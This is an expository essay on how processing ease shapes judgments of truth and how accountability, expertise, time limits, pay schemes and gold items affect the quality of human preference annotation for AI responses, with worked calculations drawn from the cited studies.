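Bonuses have also done little to reduce other errors. In the Moses illusion, people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Speckmann found that paying people for correct answers reduced this error only slightly, if at all. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for good performance on several well-known reasoning problems. The students spent much longer on their answers but improved little or not at all.

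Bonuses seem to reliably increase effort, but whether that effort improves judgments depends on what people can do with it. A judge who can reread an argument, look up a date or run a piece of code can use extra time to be more accurate. None of the truth-effect experiments with bonuses gave participants such an opportunity.

### Having to explain a judgment

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to someone else. It costs less than a bonus, and the judge doesn't need to be paid for each correct answer, which helps when nobody knows what the correct answer is. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds of accountability improve judgment. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience

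- whose views they don't know,
- which cares about accuracy,
- which is interested in how they reach the judgment more than in the outcome,
- which is reasonably well informed, and
- which has a legitimate reason to ask.

If people know what the audience thinks, they can adopt its opinion instead of thinking for themselves. If they don't learn that they are accountable until after they have decided, they tend to look for arguments that defend their decision. If the audience cares only about the outcome, people may defend a poor decision more stubbornly because admitting a mistake would reflect badly on them.

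Tetlock showed in 1983 that the timing of accountability matters. His participants read evidence about a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who were not accountable gave too much weight to the evidence that came first. Telling people they were accountable removed this bias if they were told before reading the evidence, but not if they were told afterwards. Jalbert and colleagues found the same pattern with warnings about false claims.

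Accountability can also make judgments worse. In 1989, Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from useful information mixed with irrelevant details. Such details usually make predictions less extreme than the useful information warrants. Accountable participants considered more of the information, both useful and irrelevant, and so showed more of this bias. The result suggests that accountability makes people use more cues but doesn't make them better at choosing them. An accountable judge who regards fluent prose as a sign of competence might give it more weight and cite it in her explanation.

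None of the experiments on ease described here made participants accountable, so the findings on accountability apply to ease only by analogy. The handwriting experiments resemble real grading, where teachers answer to pupils, parents and examination boards, but the readers in those experiments did not have to defend their grades.

To test the effect of accountability directly, researchers could copy the same essays in neat and poor handwriting and assign them to graders at random. They would tell half of the graders beforehand that they must explain their grades to an examiner whose opinion they don't know. If neat handwriting raised grades less among these graders than among the others, accountability would have reduced the influence of legibility.

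This is plausible because a grader who has to cite passages must read them properly. But a grader who doesn't realise that handwriting has influenced her can always find something in the essay to justify the grade. If she gives an essay in messy handwriting a C, she may sincerely explain that its argument is hard to follow.

### Are some people less influenced by ease?

If it is hard to make people more careful, an organiser might look for people who are already careful. Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. People who are high in it should rely less on ease if the heuristic-systematic model is right, and more if self-validation is the stronger process.

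Results on need for cognition and the truth effect are inconclusive. *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) summarises two studies from the 1990s that found no relationship. In a 2020 study by Newman and colleagues, people with a high need for cognition showed a larger truth effect, but only if they had not been warned about false claims. The difference was not significant in a second experiment. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking process statements more thoroughly the first time, so repetition makes the statements easier for them to process later.

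De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*, combined seven studies with 2,196 participants. Six used trivia and one used political headlines. They measured intelligence, preferences for intuition or analysis, and the need for closure, a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity. They also used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which contains questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now second, but many people say first.

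All seven studies found a truth effect, but none of these characteristics was consistently related to its size. For intelligence, the data were 21 times more probable if there was no relationship than if there was one. This ratio was 7.8 for the Cognitive Reflection Test and 10.5 for the need for closure, which only one study measured. A preference for rational thinking was associated with a larger truth effect in one study and a smaller one in another. Brashier and Rand likewise found that people who did well on a reflection test did not respond more to the bonus than others did.

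De keersmaecker and colleagues mention that intelligence may affect the truth effect in two opposite ways that cancel out. Intelligent people may remember statements better, which makes repeated ones feel easier to process, but they may also rely less on that feeling. A simple correlation between intelligence and the truth effect can't separate the two influences.

A more basic problem is that one person's truth effect is very hard to measure. Suppose everyone has a 60 percent chance of calling a repeated statement true and a 50 percent chance of calling a new one true, so that everyone's true effect is 10 points. If each person judges 20 statements of each kind, chance alone gives their individual scores a standard deviation of about 16 points around that value. More than a fifth of the people would appear to trust repeated statements less than new ones. Most of this noise cancels out in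 an average over hundreds of people, so the average effect can still be measured precisely.

Calio and colleagues measured how stable a person's truth effect is over time. In their first experiment, 166 people completed two sessions about a week apart and rated 20 repeated and 20 new statements in each. The truth effect appeared both times, but the size of a person's effect in the first session barely correlated with its size in the second (r = 0.04). In another experiment, 116 students rated statements in three weekly sessions, and the researchers calculated the truth effect from the change in ratings of the same statements. The correlation between the two resulting scores was 0.12.

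They also checked whether the scores were consistent within a session, by randomly splitting each person's ratings in half and correlating the halves. A good test gives a high correlation. The estimates ranged from −0.15 to 0.11 in the first experiment and were 0.04 and 0.20 in the second. The low correlation between sessions could be due to poor measurement, so it doesn't show that people's susceptibility changes from week to week.

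Unreliable scores also hide relationships with other characteristics. According to a standard formula,

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If an intelligence test has a reliability of 0.8 and truth-effect scores have a reliability of 0.1, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.14 (0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.1)), and a true correlation of 0.2 as about 0.06. De keersmaecker and colleagues had 606 people in their three studies of intelligence, which gave them a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 but not one of 0.06. Their results count against a strong relationship between intelligence and the truth effect, but they could easily have missed a modest one.

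Better measurement does reveal differences between people. In *The truth revisited*, Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020) reanalysed eight data sets with a model that separates real differences from chance. Most people showed the usual truth effect, but a minority reliably trusted repeated statements less than new ones. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, a 2025 preprint by De keersmaecker, Wiernik, Roets and Unkelbach, reports two experiments in Belgium and the United Kingdom with 543 participants, who each made 200 judgments in five sessions over 33 days. Some people consistently showed a larger truth effect than others. Many had an effect close to zero, and relatively few had a large one. Unlike Schnuerch and colleagues, the researchers found no evidence that repetition meaningfully reduces some people's belief.

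The preprint and the experiments by Calio and colleagues seem to contradict each other, but the number of judgments could explain much of the difference. Another standard formula gives the reliability of a test that is k times as long as one with reliability r:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If 20 judgments have a reliability of 0.1, 200 judgments would have a reliability of about 0.53. That is enough to show that people differ, but too low for making good decisions about individuals. Reaching 0.8, a respectable reliability for a selection test, would take 720 judgments. An organiser who gives applicants a short quiz with repeated and new statements, and hires those with the smallest truth effect, would therefore be choosing almost at random.

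## Choosing judges who know the subject

A test of what applicants know about a subject is far more reliable than a test of how strongly repetition affects them. Dual-process theories also support selecting for knowledge, because people who can retrieve the answer should have little need to judge a claim by how easy it is to process. Researchers long assumed this and used obscure trivia in their experiments, expecting the truth effect only where people were unsure.

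### Falsehoods that people know to be false

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this assumption with statements on familiar and obscure subjects. They first estimated what people knew from norms, which record how many people in an earlier sample could answer each question. They treated an answer as known if about 60 percent of that sample had got it right. They also measured each participant's own knowledge with a multiple-choice test at the end of the experiment. By both measures, repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what people knew.

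The norms were lenient, since up to four in ten people may not have known that a "known" falsehood was false. The individual test avoided this problem, but participants took it after reading the falsehoods, some of them twice. Someone persuaded by repetition might have chosen the false answer, and the researchers would have counted that statement as unknown. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, therefore tested people's knowledge before the experiment, and again found a truth effect for falsehoods that participants knew to be false.

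### Knowledge first or ease first

Fazio and Brashier's team also asked which prevails when a person has both relevant knowledge and a feeling of ease. They compared two multinomial processing tree models. A model of this kind divides a judgment into steps that each happen with some probability, and adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to the same answer. Both models use three probabilities:

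- K, that people retrieve the relevant knowledge and answer correctly,
- F, that they rely on ease and answer "true", and
- G, that they answer "true" when they have to guess.

In the knowledge-first model, people use ease only if they fail to retrieve the answer:

share of true statements judged true = K + (1 − K) × F + (1 − K) × (1 − F) × G

share of false statements judged true = (1 − K) × F + (1 − K) × (1 − F) × G

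In the ease-first model, people use knowledge only if they don't rely on ease:

share of true statements judged true = F + (1 − F) × K + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

share of false statements judged true = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

"First" refers to which one decides the answer, not to which comes to mind sooner, so neither model implies anything about deadlines.

Suppose K is 0.8 for known statements and 0 for unknown ones, and G is 0.5. Suppose also that F is 0 for new statements and 0.1 for repeated ones. The models then predict these shares of "true" answers:

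| | New | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, ease first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, true | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Known, false | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Unknown, true or false | 50% | 55% | 55% |

If people use knowledge first, repetition adds only 1 point to the "true" answers for known statements. If they use ease first, it adds 1 point for true statements and 9 for false ones. The average of 5 points is the same as for unknown statements, so in that case knowledge does not reduce the average effect of repetition. The increase for true statements is small because people already accept nearly all of them. The models therefore differ mainly in their predictions for statements that people know are false.

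Judges who know the subject are much more accurate in either model, so an organiser should prefer them. Even in the model where ease comes first, they accept 19 percent of the repeated falsehoods in this example, while people without knowledge accept 55 percent. The models differ on whether knowledgeable judges still need protection from differences in ease.

In the 2015 experiment, the ease-first model fitted the data well and the knowledge-first model did not. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes rely on ease even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly.

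However, F may reflect more than ease. Someone may call a repeated statement true because she remembers reading it and takes that as support, whether or not it feels easy to process. *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* (2009), by Christoph Unkelbach and Christoph Stahl, models ease and recollection separately. The 2015 models have no separate step for recollection, so it would count towards F. But Unkelbach and Stahl's results can't show whether knowledge or ease prevails, because their participants knew almost nothing about the statements.

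### Having knowledge without retrieving it

Oliver Schmidt and Daniel Heck tested both models again in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*. In each of their three experiments, they told one group that most of the statements were false and another that most were true. This should change how often people guess "true" without changing what they know, which makes guessing easier to separate from knowledge. A simple average over the six groups gives these shares of statements judged true (the last column comes from the unrounded figures):

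| | New | Repeated | Truth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, true | 77% | 81% | 4 points |
| Known, false | 21% | 31% | 10 points |
| Unknown, true | 53% | 61% | 9 points |
| Unknown, false | 41% | 51% | 9 points |

Repetition increased belief in known falsehoods about as much as in unknown statements. It had a smaller effect on known truths, which most people already accepted. The ease-first model predicts this pattern. Repetition also made people slightly worse at telling known truths from known falsehoods, since the gap in belief between them shrank from 56 to 50 points.

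But the knowledge-first model can produce a similar pattern if people retrieve their knowledge less often for false statements than for true ones. The original version assumed they do so equally often for both. When Schmidt and Heck dropped this assumption and reanalysed the 2015 data, the knowledge-first model also fitted well. Under this version, people retrieved their knowledge for an estimated 68 percent of the known true statements but only 26 percent of the known false ones. The second estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 48 percent.

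With these estimates, even the knowledge-first model predicts that repetition affects known falsehoods more than known truths. In the earlier example, repetition added 5 points when people retrieved nothing. If they fail to retrieve their knowledge for 32 percent of the truths and 74 percent of the falsehoods, repetition adds 1.6 points for truths and 3.7 for falsehoods. Schmidt and Heck's experiments on the whole supported the ease-first model, but the researchers could not reject this version of the knowledge-first model.

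There is good reason to expect people to retrieve less relevant knowledge when a statement is false. In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, Shechter and Klauer (2025) use the example of a false claim that desert animals are often nocturnal, which means they sleep during the night. The fact stored in memory is that nocturnal animals sleep during the day. The true version of the sentence calls this fact to mind more easily because it matches it more closely. A reader of the false version who recalls the fact must still notice that it contradicts the sentence.

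A multiple-choice test is easier because it shows the correct answer next to the wrong one, so people can pass it and still accept the false sentence when they read it alone. The students in Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh's experiments had the same difficulty rejecting falsehoods unless they had rated their truth on first reading.

Some people may be better at using their knowledge. In *Competing cues*, Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) had people read statements that contradicted what they knew. They concluded that older adults rely on their knowledge even when such statements feel easy to process. Perhaps decades of use make facts easier to retrieve, but older and younger people also differ in many other ways.

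These results suggest a better way for organisers to test applicants. Multiple-choice questions test whether applicants recognise the right answer, but judges usually have to notice mistakes that nobody has pointed out. Organisers could get closer to the real task by giving applicants a smoothly written passage with a few errors and asking them whether it is accurate.

### Absurd claims and helpful hints

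Shechter and Klauer also reanalysed seven existing data sets, allowing knowledge to differ between true and false statements. The ease-first model fitted one data set better and the knowledge-first model fitted another better, but the two usually fitted about equally well. The researchers therefore designed two experiments in which the models' predictions would differ more.

The first experiment used statements that almost anyone would recognise as false. The researchers reasoned that if people rely on ease first, repetition should make them accept some of these statements. They took 120 true statements and a plausible false version of each from earlier research, and wrote an absurd version of each. Each of 198 online participants saw only one version of each statement, rated half of the statements for interest, and then judged all 120 as true or false.

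The truth effect differed significantly (p = .022) between true statements (0.37 standard deviations), plausible falsehoods (0.25) and absurd ones (0.17). The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the ease-first model fitted them poorly, even when Shechter and Klauer allowed for the possibility that absurd statements feel harder to process and gain less ease from repetition.

Even so, repetition slightly increased belief in the absurd statements (p = .021), and the experiment doesn't rule out every way ease could influence knowledgeable people. In the ease-first model, ease either determines the answer by itself or has no influence. In the lens model, ease slightly strengthens the case for a statement, which may not be enough to make anyone accept an absurd one.

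Suppose that repetition raises belief in every statement by 0.3 standard deviations, and that people answer "true" when their belief is strong enough. The share who accept a statement would then rise from 50 to 62 percent for an ambiguous statement, but only from 5 to 9 percent for an absurd one. The truth effect would look much smaller for absurd statements, even though repetition raised belief in both equally. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, built a model that corrects for this distortion. With it, they found in data from two earlier studies that the truth effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements.

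Results from a diffusion model also suggest that ease and knowledge can influence an answer together. In such a model, evidence builds up until it is strong enough to decide between two answers. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports an experiment with 75 participants in which repetition affected how evidence built up and also gave people an initial bias towards "true". Knowledge could contribute to the same build-up, and strong knowledge could outweigh ease without removing its influence.

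In their second experiment, Shechter and Klauer gave people the relevant knowledge just before they needed it. The 126 participants, all students at the University of Freiburg, read a hint before each statement and could still see the hint while judging the statement. For the false claim that a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine, the helpful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Unhelpful hints were about unrelated subjects.

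Helpful hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not detectably reduce the truth effect. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the ease-first model, but this time its predictions differed significantly from the data (p = .001). One reason is that repetition affected judgments of true statements more than judgments of false ones, whereas both models predict the opposite.

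This is some evidence for the knowledge-first model, but it comes mainly from absurd statements, and few errors in a well-written text are absurd. The hints are closer to what an organiser could provide, such as a reference answer next to the text. Judges with a reference answer should make fewer mistakes, but ease may still influence their judgments when they are unsure.

### Experts and AI responses

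Asking applicants whether they know a subject is a poor way to find experts. In the four experiments of *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024), 773 people read trivia statements and later said whether they had known each one before the study. They were more likely to claim prior knowledge of statements they had already read during the study, according to PsyPost's *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?*. An applicant who has often seen popular claims about a subject may therefore sincerely overestimate her knowledge of it.

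General familiarity with a field may also make new claims about it feel easier to process. Annika Stump argues that related knowledge can have this effect even when it doesn't settle whether a claim is true, because the claim connects with more of what a person already knows. So a cardiologist might find a false statement about kidneys easier to accept than a layperson would. This is a reason to choose judges who know the particular subject, not just a neighbouring one.

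All these experiments used single statements, whereas judges of AI responses compare whole texts. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had experts and lay readers judge the same literary passages, some by trained writers and some by language models. Neither group knew which were which. When the models were only prompted, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, while the results for lay readers were mixed. When the researchers further trained a model on the complete works of the author it was imitating, the experts preferred the model's passages.

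Expertise clearly affected these preferences, but the passages differed in many ways. The experts may have given less weight to smooth prose, or they may have noticed qualities that lay readers missed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need versions of the same text that differ only in how easy they are to read.

Even then, the results could be misleading. Suppose judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, and the researchers vary which one is easier to read. These invented figures show how often each group chooses the correct answer:

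| | Correct answer easier | Incorrect answer easier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Non-experts | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

In terms of the lens model, experts give ease almost the same weight as non-experts, but they give content much more weight. In percentages, experts appear to rely on ease half as much, because percentages change less near the end of the scale. On the normal curve, the differences for the two groups are 0.44 and 0.51 standard deviations.

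Giving extra weight to content prevents many mistakes, because a clear difference in quality then outweighs a difference in ease. It doesn't help when two responses are equally good, because content then favours neither. In that case, experts who give ease its usual weight would still tend to choose the smoother response, so hiring them would not remove a typicality bias.

High agreement among experts doesn't show that they recognise the same errors, because they may all like the same fluent answer. If experts are paid by the hour while non-experts work quickly for a fixed payment per item, any difference between the groups could come from time or pay instead of knowledge.

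## Time limits and pay in preference annotation

Annotators paid per item earn less per hour when they stop to check claims, while those paid by the hour do not. Pay and time limits therefore affect how much of a response annotators read and verify, and so perhaps how much they rely on processing ease.

### From prompt to recorded choice

An annotator who compares two AI responses reads the prompt and both responses, perhaps checks some of the claims in them, decides which response is better and records the choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants saw both responses side by side and picked one of five answers, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. They could add a note to explain their choice.

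Reading alone can take minutes. To train a summarisation model in 2020, an OpenAI team led by Nisan Stiennon had people compare short summaries of Reddit posts, but many annotators now compare much longer texts. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, two stories take 3 minutes and 45 seconds to read, which leaves less than a minute and a half for everything else.

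The slowest of these annotators had a median time of 418 seconds. The fastest had a median of 108 seconds, less than half the time it takes to read both stories at an ordinary speed. The fastest annotator's judgments may have been superficial, but leaving them out changed the results about as much as leaving out those of some much slower annotators.

Explaining a choice seems to add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query, and 455 seconds (9 percent longer) when they also marked passages they liked or disliked. The researchers suggest that people have to work out their reasons for a hard choice anyway. *Why Is That Relevant?* reports a similar result from 10,000 crowd judgments of whether web pages were relevant to a search. Experienced workers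 who had to give a rationale took almost no longer, and their judgments were more reliable.

Annotators work faster on simpler tasks. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports 45 seconds per example for a choice between two responses and 53 seconds for a five-point scale. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students each worked about six hours and together produced 10,800 labels, or one every six seconds per student. They only had to judge whether an answer was correct, not which of two was better.

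People don't spend proportionally more time on longer texts. *Hear Me Out* (2023) describes a study in which people judging the relevance of documents took about 10 seconds to read 100 words and 25 seconds to read 1,000. The second figure is 2,400 words a minute, so they must have skipped most of the text. Skipping may be harmless when one paragraph shows that a document is about the right subject, but it is riskier when someone compares two answers, because the only error may be in a paragraph they skipped.

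In interviews for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), several preference annotators said they sometimes skimmed long responses and relied on heuristics to decide which was better. They had to understand code and judge responses on seven dimensions from the perspective of an imagined user. Pairs of annotators agreed on 94 percent of comparisons for ordinary prompts but only 40 percent for personalised prompts, which tend to be longer and produce longer responses. However, each figure comes from only a few dozen comparisons, and personalised prompts also leave more room for honest disagreement, so skimming may explain only part of the difference.

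### Hard limits, expected times and targets

A hard limit ends the task, or the pay for it, at a fixed moment. An expected time is an estimate of how long an item takes, which organisers often use to set pay. A productivity target sets the output expected per day or week.

Suppose an annotator needs 5 minutes for an easy comparison and 15 for a hard one, and the two kinds are equally common. She can meet a target of six comparisons an hour by using the time she saves on the easy ones for the hard ones. A strict limit of 10 minutes per comparison would cut off every hard one, because she could not carry over the time she saved.

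Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a freelance communications expert who was evaluating AI output for a leading AI laboratory when the client sharply cut the time for each task. Workers then received no pay for assignments that ran over. Under such a rule, a worker who has ten minutes for a task and still has a claim to check after nine risks losing her pay for the whole task if she checks it.

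Raters can also face time limits and task targets together. PC Press' *Hiljade umornih ljudi trenira Google AI da izgleda pametno*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes a technical writer from Texas who rated the output of Google's AI products for a contractor. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. If each task took the full ten minutes, 48 tasks would fill an eight-hour day without a break.

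These are individual accounts, but others describe the same trend. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers on such platforms, and nearly all reported growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer earned 21 dollars an hour labelling videos for Meta until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at 16 dollars. Workers with complaints may be more willing to talk to journalists, so the interviews don't show how common these conditions are.

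Researchers sometimes limit annotation time on purpose. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), evaluators compared 250 pairs of responses under a time limit meant to imitate users' quick judgments. Such a limit makes sense for predicting which response users will like at a glance, but it is less suitable for identifying which response is correct, because users may not discover an error until they act on the answer.

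### What a minute of checking costs

A piece rate is a fixed payment for each completed item. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) paid three postgraduates 5 cents for each annotated sample and expected a sample to take 20 seconds on average. At that pace, an annotator completes 180 samples an hour and earns 9 dollars, while taking 60 seconds per sample reduces hourly earnings to 3 dollars.

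The table repeats this calculation for other times, including the medians or averages for the pairs of stories (312 seconds) and the difficult queries (419 seconds). It also gives the piece rate at which an annotator would earn 15 dollars an hour.

| Time per item | Items per hour | Hourly earnings at 5 cents per item | Piece rate for $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 360 | $18.00 | $0.04 |
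| 20 seconds | 180 | $9.00 | $0.08 |
| 60 seconds | 60 | $3.00 | $0.25 |
| 312 seconds | 11.5 | $0.58 | $1.30 |
| 419 seconds | 8.6 | $0.43 | $1.75 |

An expected time can influence annotators even if nobody enforces it, because their pay depends on it. A person reading at an ordinary speed gets through about 80 words in 20 seconds, which is less than one paragraph of many chatbot answers. Liu, Yi and colleagues also asked their annotators to review all their scores at the end. If this took another 10 seconds per sample without extra pay, the hourly wage would fall from 9 dollars to 6.

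The experiment with quick judgments also paid evaluators per pair completed, which the researchers expected to encourage careful work. By itself, a piece rate encourages haste, because people who work faster earn more per hour. A fixed sum for a whole batch has the same effect. The three students who together produced 10,800 labels each received a $75 gift card, which comes to $12.50 an hour or about 2 cents per label. They would have received the same amount if they had finished in three hours instead of six.

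*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) distinguishes flat payments from pay that depends on time or quality, and notes that flat payments remain the most popular because most crowdsourcing platforms offer them by default. A reported hourly rate may therefore be a flat payment divided by an expected time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an average of 15 dollars an hour on Prolific for sessions of 20 comparisons, and *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports an estimated 18 dollars an hour. If an organiser pays 5 dollars for 20 comparisons and expects them to take 20 minutes, the nominal rate is 15 dollars an hour, but an annotator who takes 40 minutes to check the answers properly earns only 7.50 dollars an hour.

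True hourly pay removes this penalty, but the organiser then bears the cost. At 15 dollars an hour, an extra 40 seconds of checking costs 17 cents per comparison, or nearly 17,000 dollars for 100,000 comparisons. Infobae reports that Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, advertises up to 180 dollars an hour for American doctors and up to 7.50 dollars for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. At those rates, the extra 40 seconds cost up to 2 dollars for a doctor and 8 cents for a Tagalog speaker. Recruiters offer a civil rights attorney up to 400 dollars an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which brings the cost to as much as 4.44 dollars. Organisers may therefore be most tempted to hurry experts, whose checking is worth the most.

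Hourly pay also gives workers a reason to take longer than they need, so organisers monitor their time. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that contractors for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, must install time-tracking software. Infobae reports that a lawsuit in Texas accuses Mercor of deducting hours before paying. Workers who expect to lose pay for time that looks unproductive may avoid slow checks even when they are paid by the hour.

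More time doesn't help people who lack the knowledge to check an answer. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported that contractors could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. They were to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. But a rater may be able to judge only the style and format of an answer about an unfamiliar subject, so ease of reading may strongly influence the rating.

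### Paying for quality

An organiser can compensate annotators for the extra work of checking by paying for good work, but must first find out who does it. Two papers from 2025 study this problem with a principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal (here an AI company) hires an agent (an annotator) without being able to see how hard the agent works.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the annotator's care by a number η between 0 and 1, the share of items that she judges attentively. She decides the rest by a mental coin flip. The company first announces how it will pay, the annotator then chooses η, and finally the company inspects n of her items and pays her. Each side wants to maximise its own benefit:

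annotator's benefit = value of the pay to her − cost of her effort

company's benefit = value of the data − pay.

The model assumes that extra care gets harder the more careful an annotator already is, so going from 95 to 96 percent is harder than going from 50 to 51. It also assumes that annotators dislike risk, so a bonus that depends partly on luck must be larger than a guaranteed payment to be equally attractive.

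The company can inspect the work through an audit, in which an expert judges some of the same items. If the two often disagree, the annotator may be careless, but she may also just have different preferences. In the model, the expected rate of agreement is

agreement = (1 + c × η) / 2,

where c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½) over the items. Here p is the probability that an attentive annotator prefers the first response, and q is the probability that the expert does.

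If both probabilities are 0.9, the better response is fairly clear and c is 0.64. A fully careful annotator agrees with the expert on 82 percent of items, and one who is careful 80 percent of the time agrees on 75.6 percent. Telling the two annotators apart with a 5 percent risk of each kind of mistake takes about 440 audited items. If both probabilities are 0.6, c is only 0.04 and the two agreement rates are 52 and 51.6 percent, so the same test would take about 170,000 items.

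Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many items even an ideal audit would need with real preference data. They found that it would need between 100 and 500 per annotator for three of their four datasets, and far fewer for the fourth because most of its preferences were clear. An annotator may label 1,000 items a week, so a company that could afford weekly audits of this size might as well have the experts do the annotation.

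Expert annotators in *JudgmentBench* (2026) spent about 242 hours on 3,069 judgments, or a little under five minutes per judgment. Roughly half of the judgments were comparisons and half were rubric-based scores. The paper values some annotators' time at $125 an hour and others' at $1,000. Even at the lower rate, a judgment costs about $10, so 100 to 500 audits would cost $1,000 to $5,000 per annotator.

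As a cheaper alternative, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing annotators some items twice and checking whether they give the same answer. This avoids the problem of different preferences, because the company compares each annotator only with herself. The expected rate of agreement is

agreement = ½ + η × (1 − δ) / 2,

where δ is the probability that she has to guess on one of the two occasions even though she is paying attention.

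Ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study repeated some comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. This makes η × (1 − δ) in the formula about 0.36, which is only approximate because participants could also answer "about the same". They may have been fully attentive but undecided about many pairs (η = 1 and δ = 0.64), or more decided but often careless (η = 0.4 and δ = 0.1). Their answers were less consistent when they had first called a response only "slightly better", which suggests that at least part of the inconsistency came from pairs that were hard to separate.

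For anyone concerned about reliance on ease, the model's main weakness is its assumption that a hurried annotator flips a coin. She may instead pick the response that reads more smoothly. If she always does this, she will make the same choice when she sees the pair again and pass the consistency check perfectly.

Coin flips also bias the data less than always picking the smoother response. Suppose an annotator compares 1,000 pairs of responses with equally good content and judges 600 of them attentively, choosing the smoother response half of the time. If she flips a coin for the other 400, the smoother response wins about 500 comparisons overall. If she picks the smoother response each time, it wins 700. Her η is 0.6 in both cases, but a model would learn to prefer smooth text from her careless choices only in the second. More data would average out the coin flips but not this preference.

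The model does help compare ways of paying for quality. A company can offer a bonus to everyone whose inspected work passes a threshold, or it can raise pay steadily with the share of inspected items that are satisfactory. Annotators who know about the threshold will aim just far enough above it to be fairly safe, and more inspections let them aim closer to it. Steadily rising pay still rewards improvement beyond that point.

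Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how much a company loses because it can't observe effort directly. When the company inspects n items, the loss is proportional to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and to 1/n with steadily rising pay. Inspecting four times as many items would cut the loss to somewhat less than half with a bonus and to a quarter with rising pay. These results describe only how quickly the loss shrinks, so a bonus could still work better when the company inspects only a few items.

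### What gold items reward

A gold item has a trusted answer, and an organiser mixes it in with other items to check an annotator's work. Gold items cost less than audits because many annotators can judge the same item. The organiser can also attach a bonus to gold items, but it has to be large enough to pay for careful work.

Suppose a batch of 100 items contains 10 gold items, and an annotator earns 5 cents per item. A quick judgment takes 20 seconds, and a careful check takes 40 more. Checking all 100 items takes an extra 4,000 seconds, in which she could have earned 10 dollars making quick judgments. The bonus must therefore exceed 10 dollars to make checking every item worthwhile, although the batch itself pays only 5 dollars. If she can recognise the gold items, she needs to check only those, which costs her 1 dollar in lost earnings. A bonus of 3 dollars would then give her reason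 to check the gold items but not the other 90.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold items should have answers that are certain and should look like ordinary items. They tested the second recommendation with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each annotator saw nine pairs of responses to questionable requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and chose the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold items.

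For half of the annotators, the gold items looked like all the others. The researchers had selected them with a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preferences, and it was more than 99.99 percent certain of the answer. The other annotators saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone received a base payment, and a bonus half as large for answering both gold items correctly. These are the shares of the other seven items that people answered correctly:

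| | Both gold items correct | At least one gold item wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Gold items with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking items separated accurate from inaccurate annotators slightly better. But the two gaps differ by only 4.1 points, which could easily be chance. If ten people in each half missed a gold item, for example, the standard error of that difference would be about seven points. Because everyone could earn the same bonus, the experiment can't show whether the bonus made people more careful.

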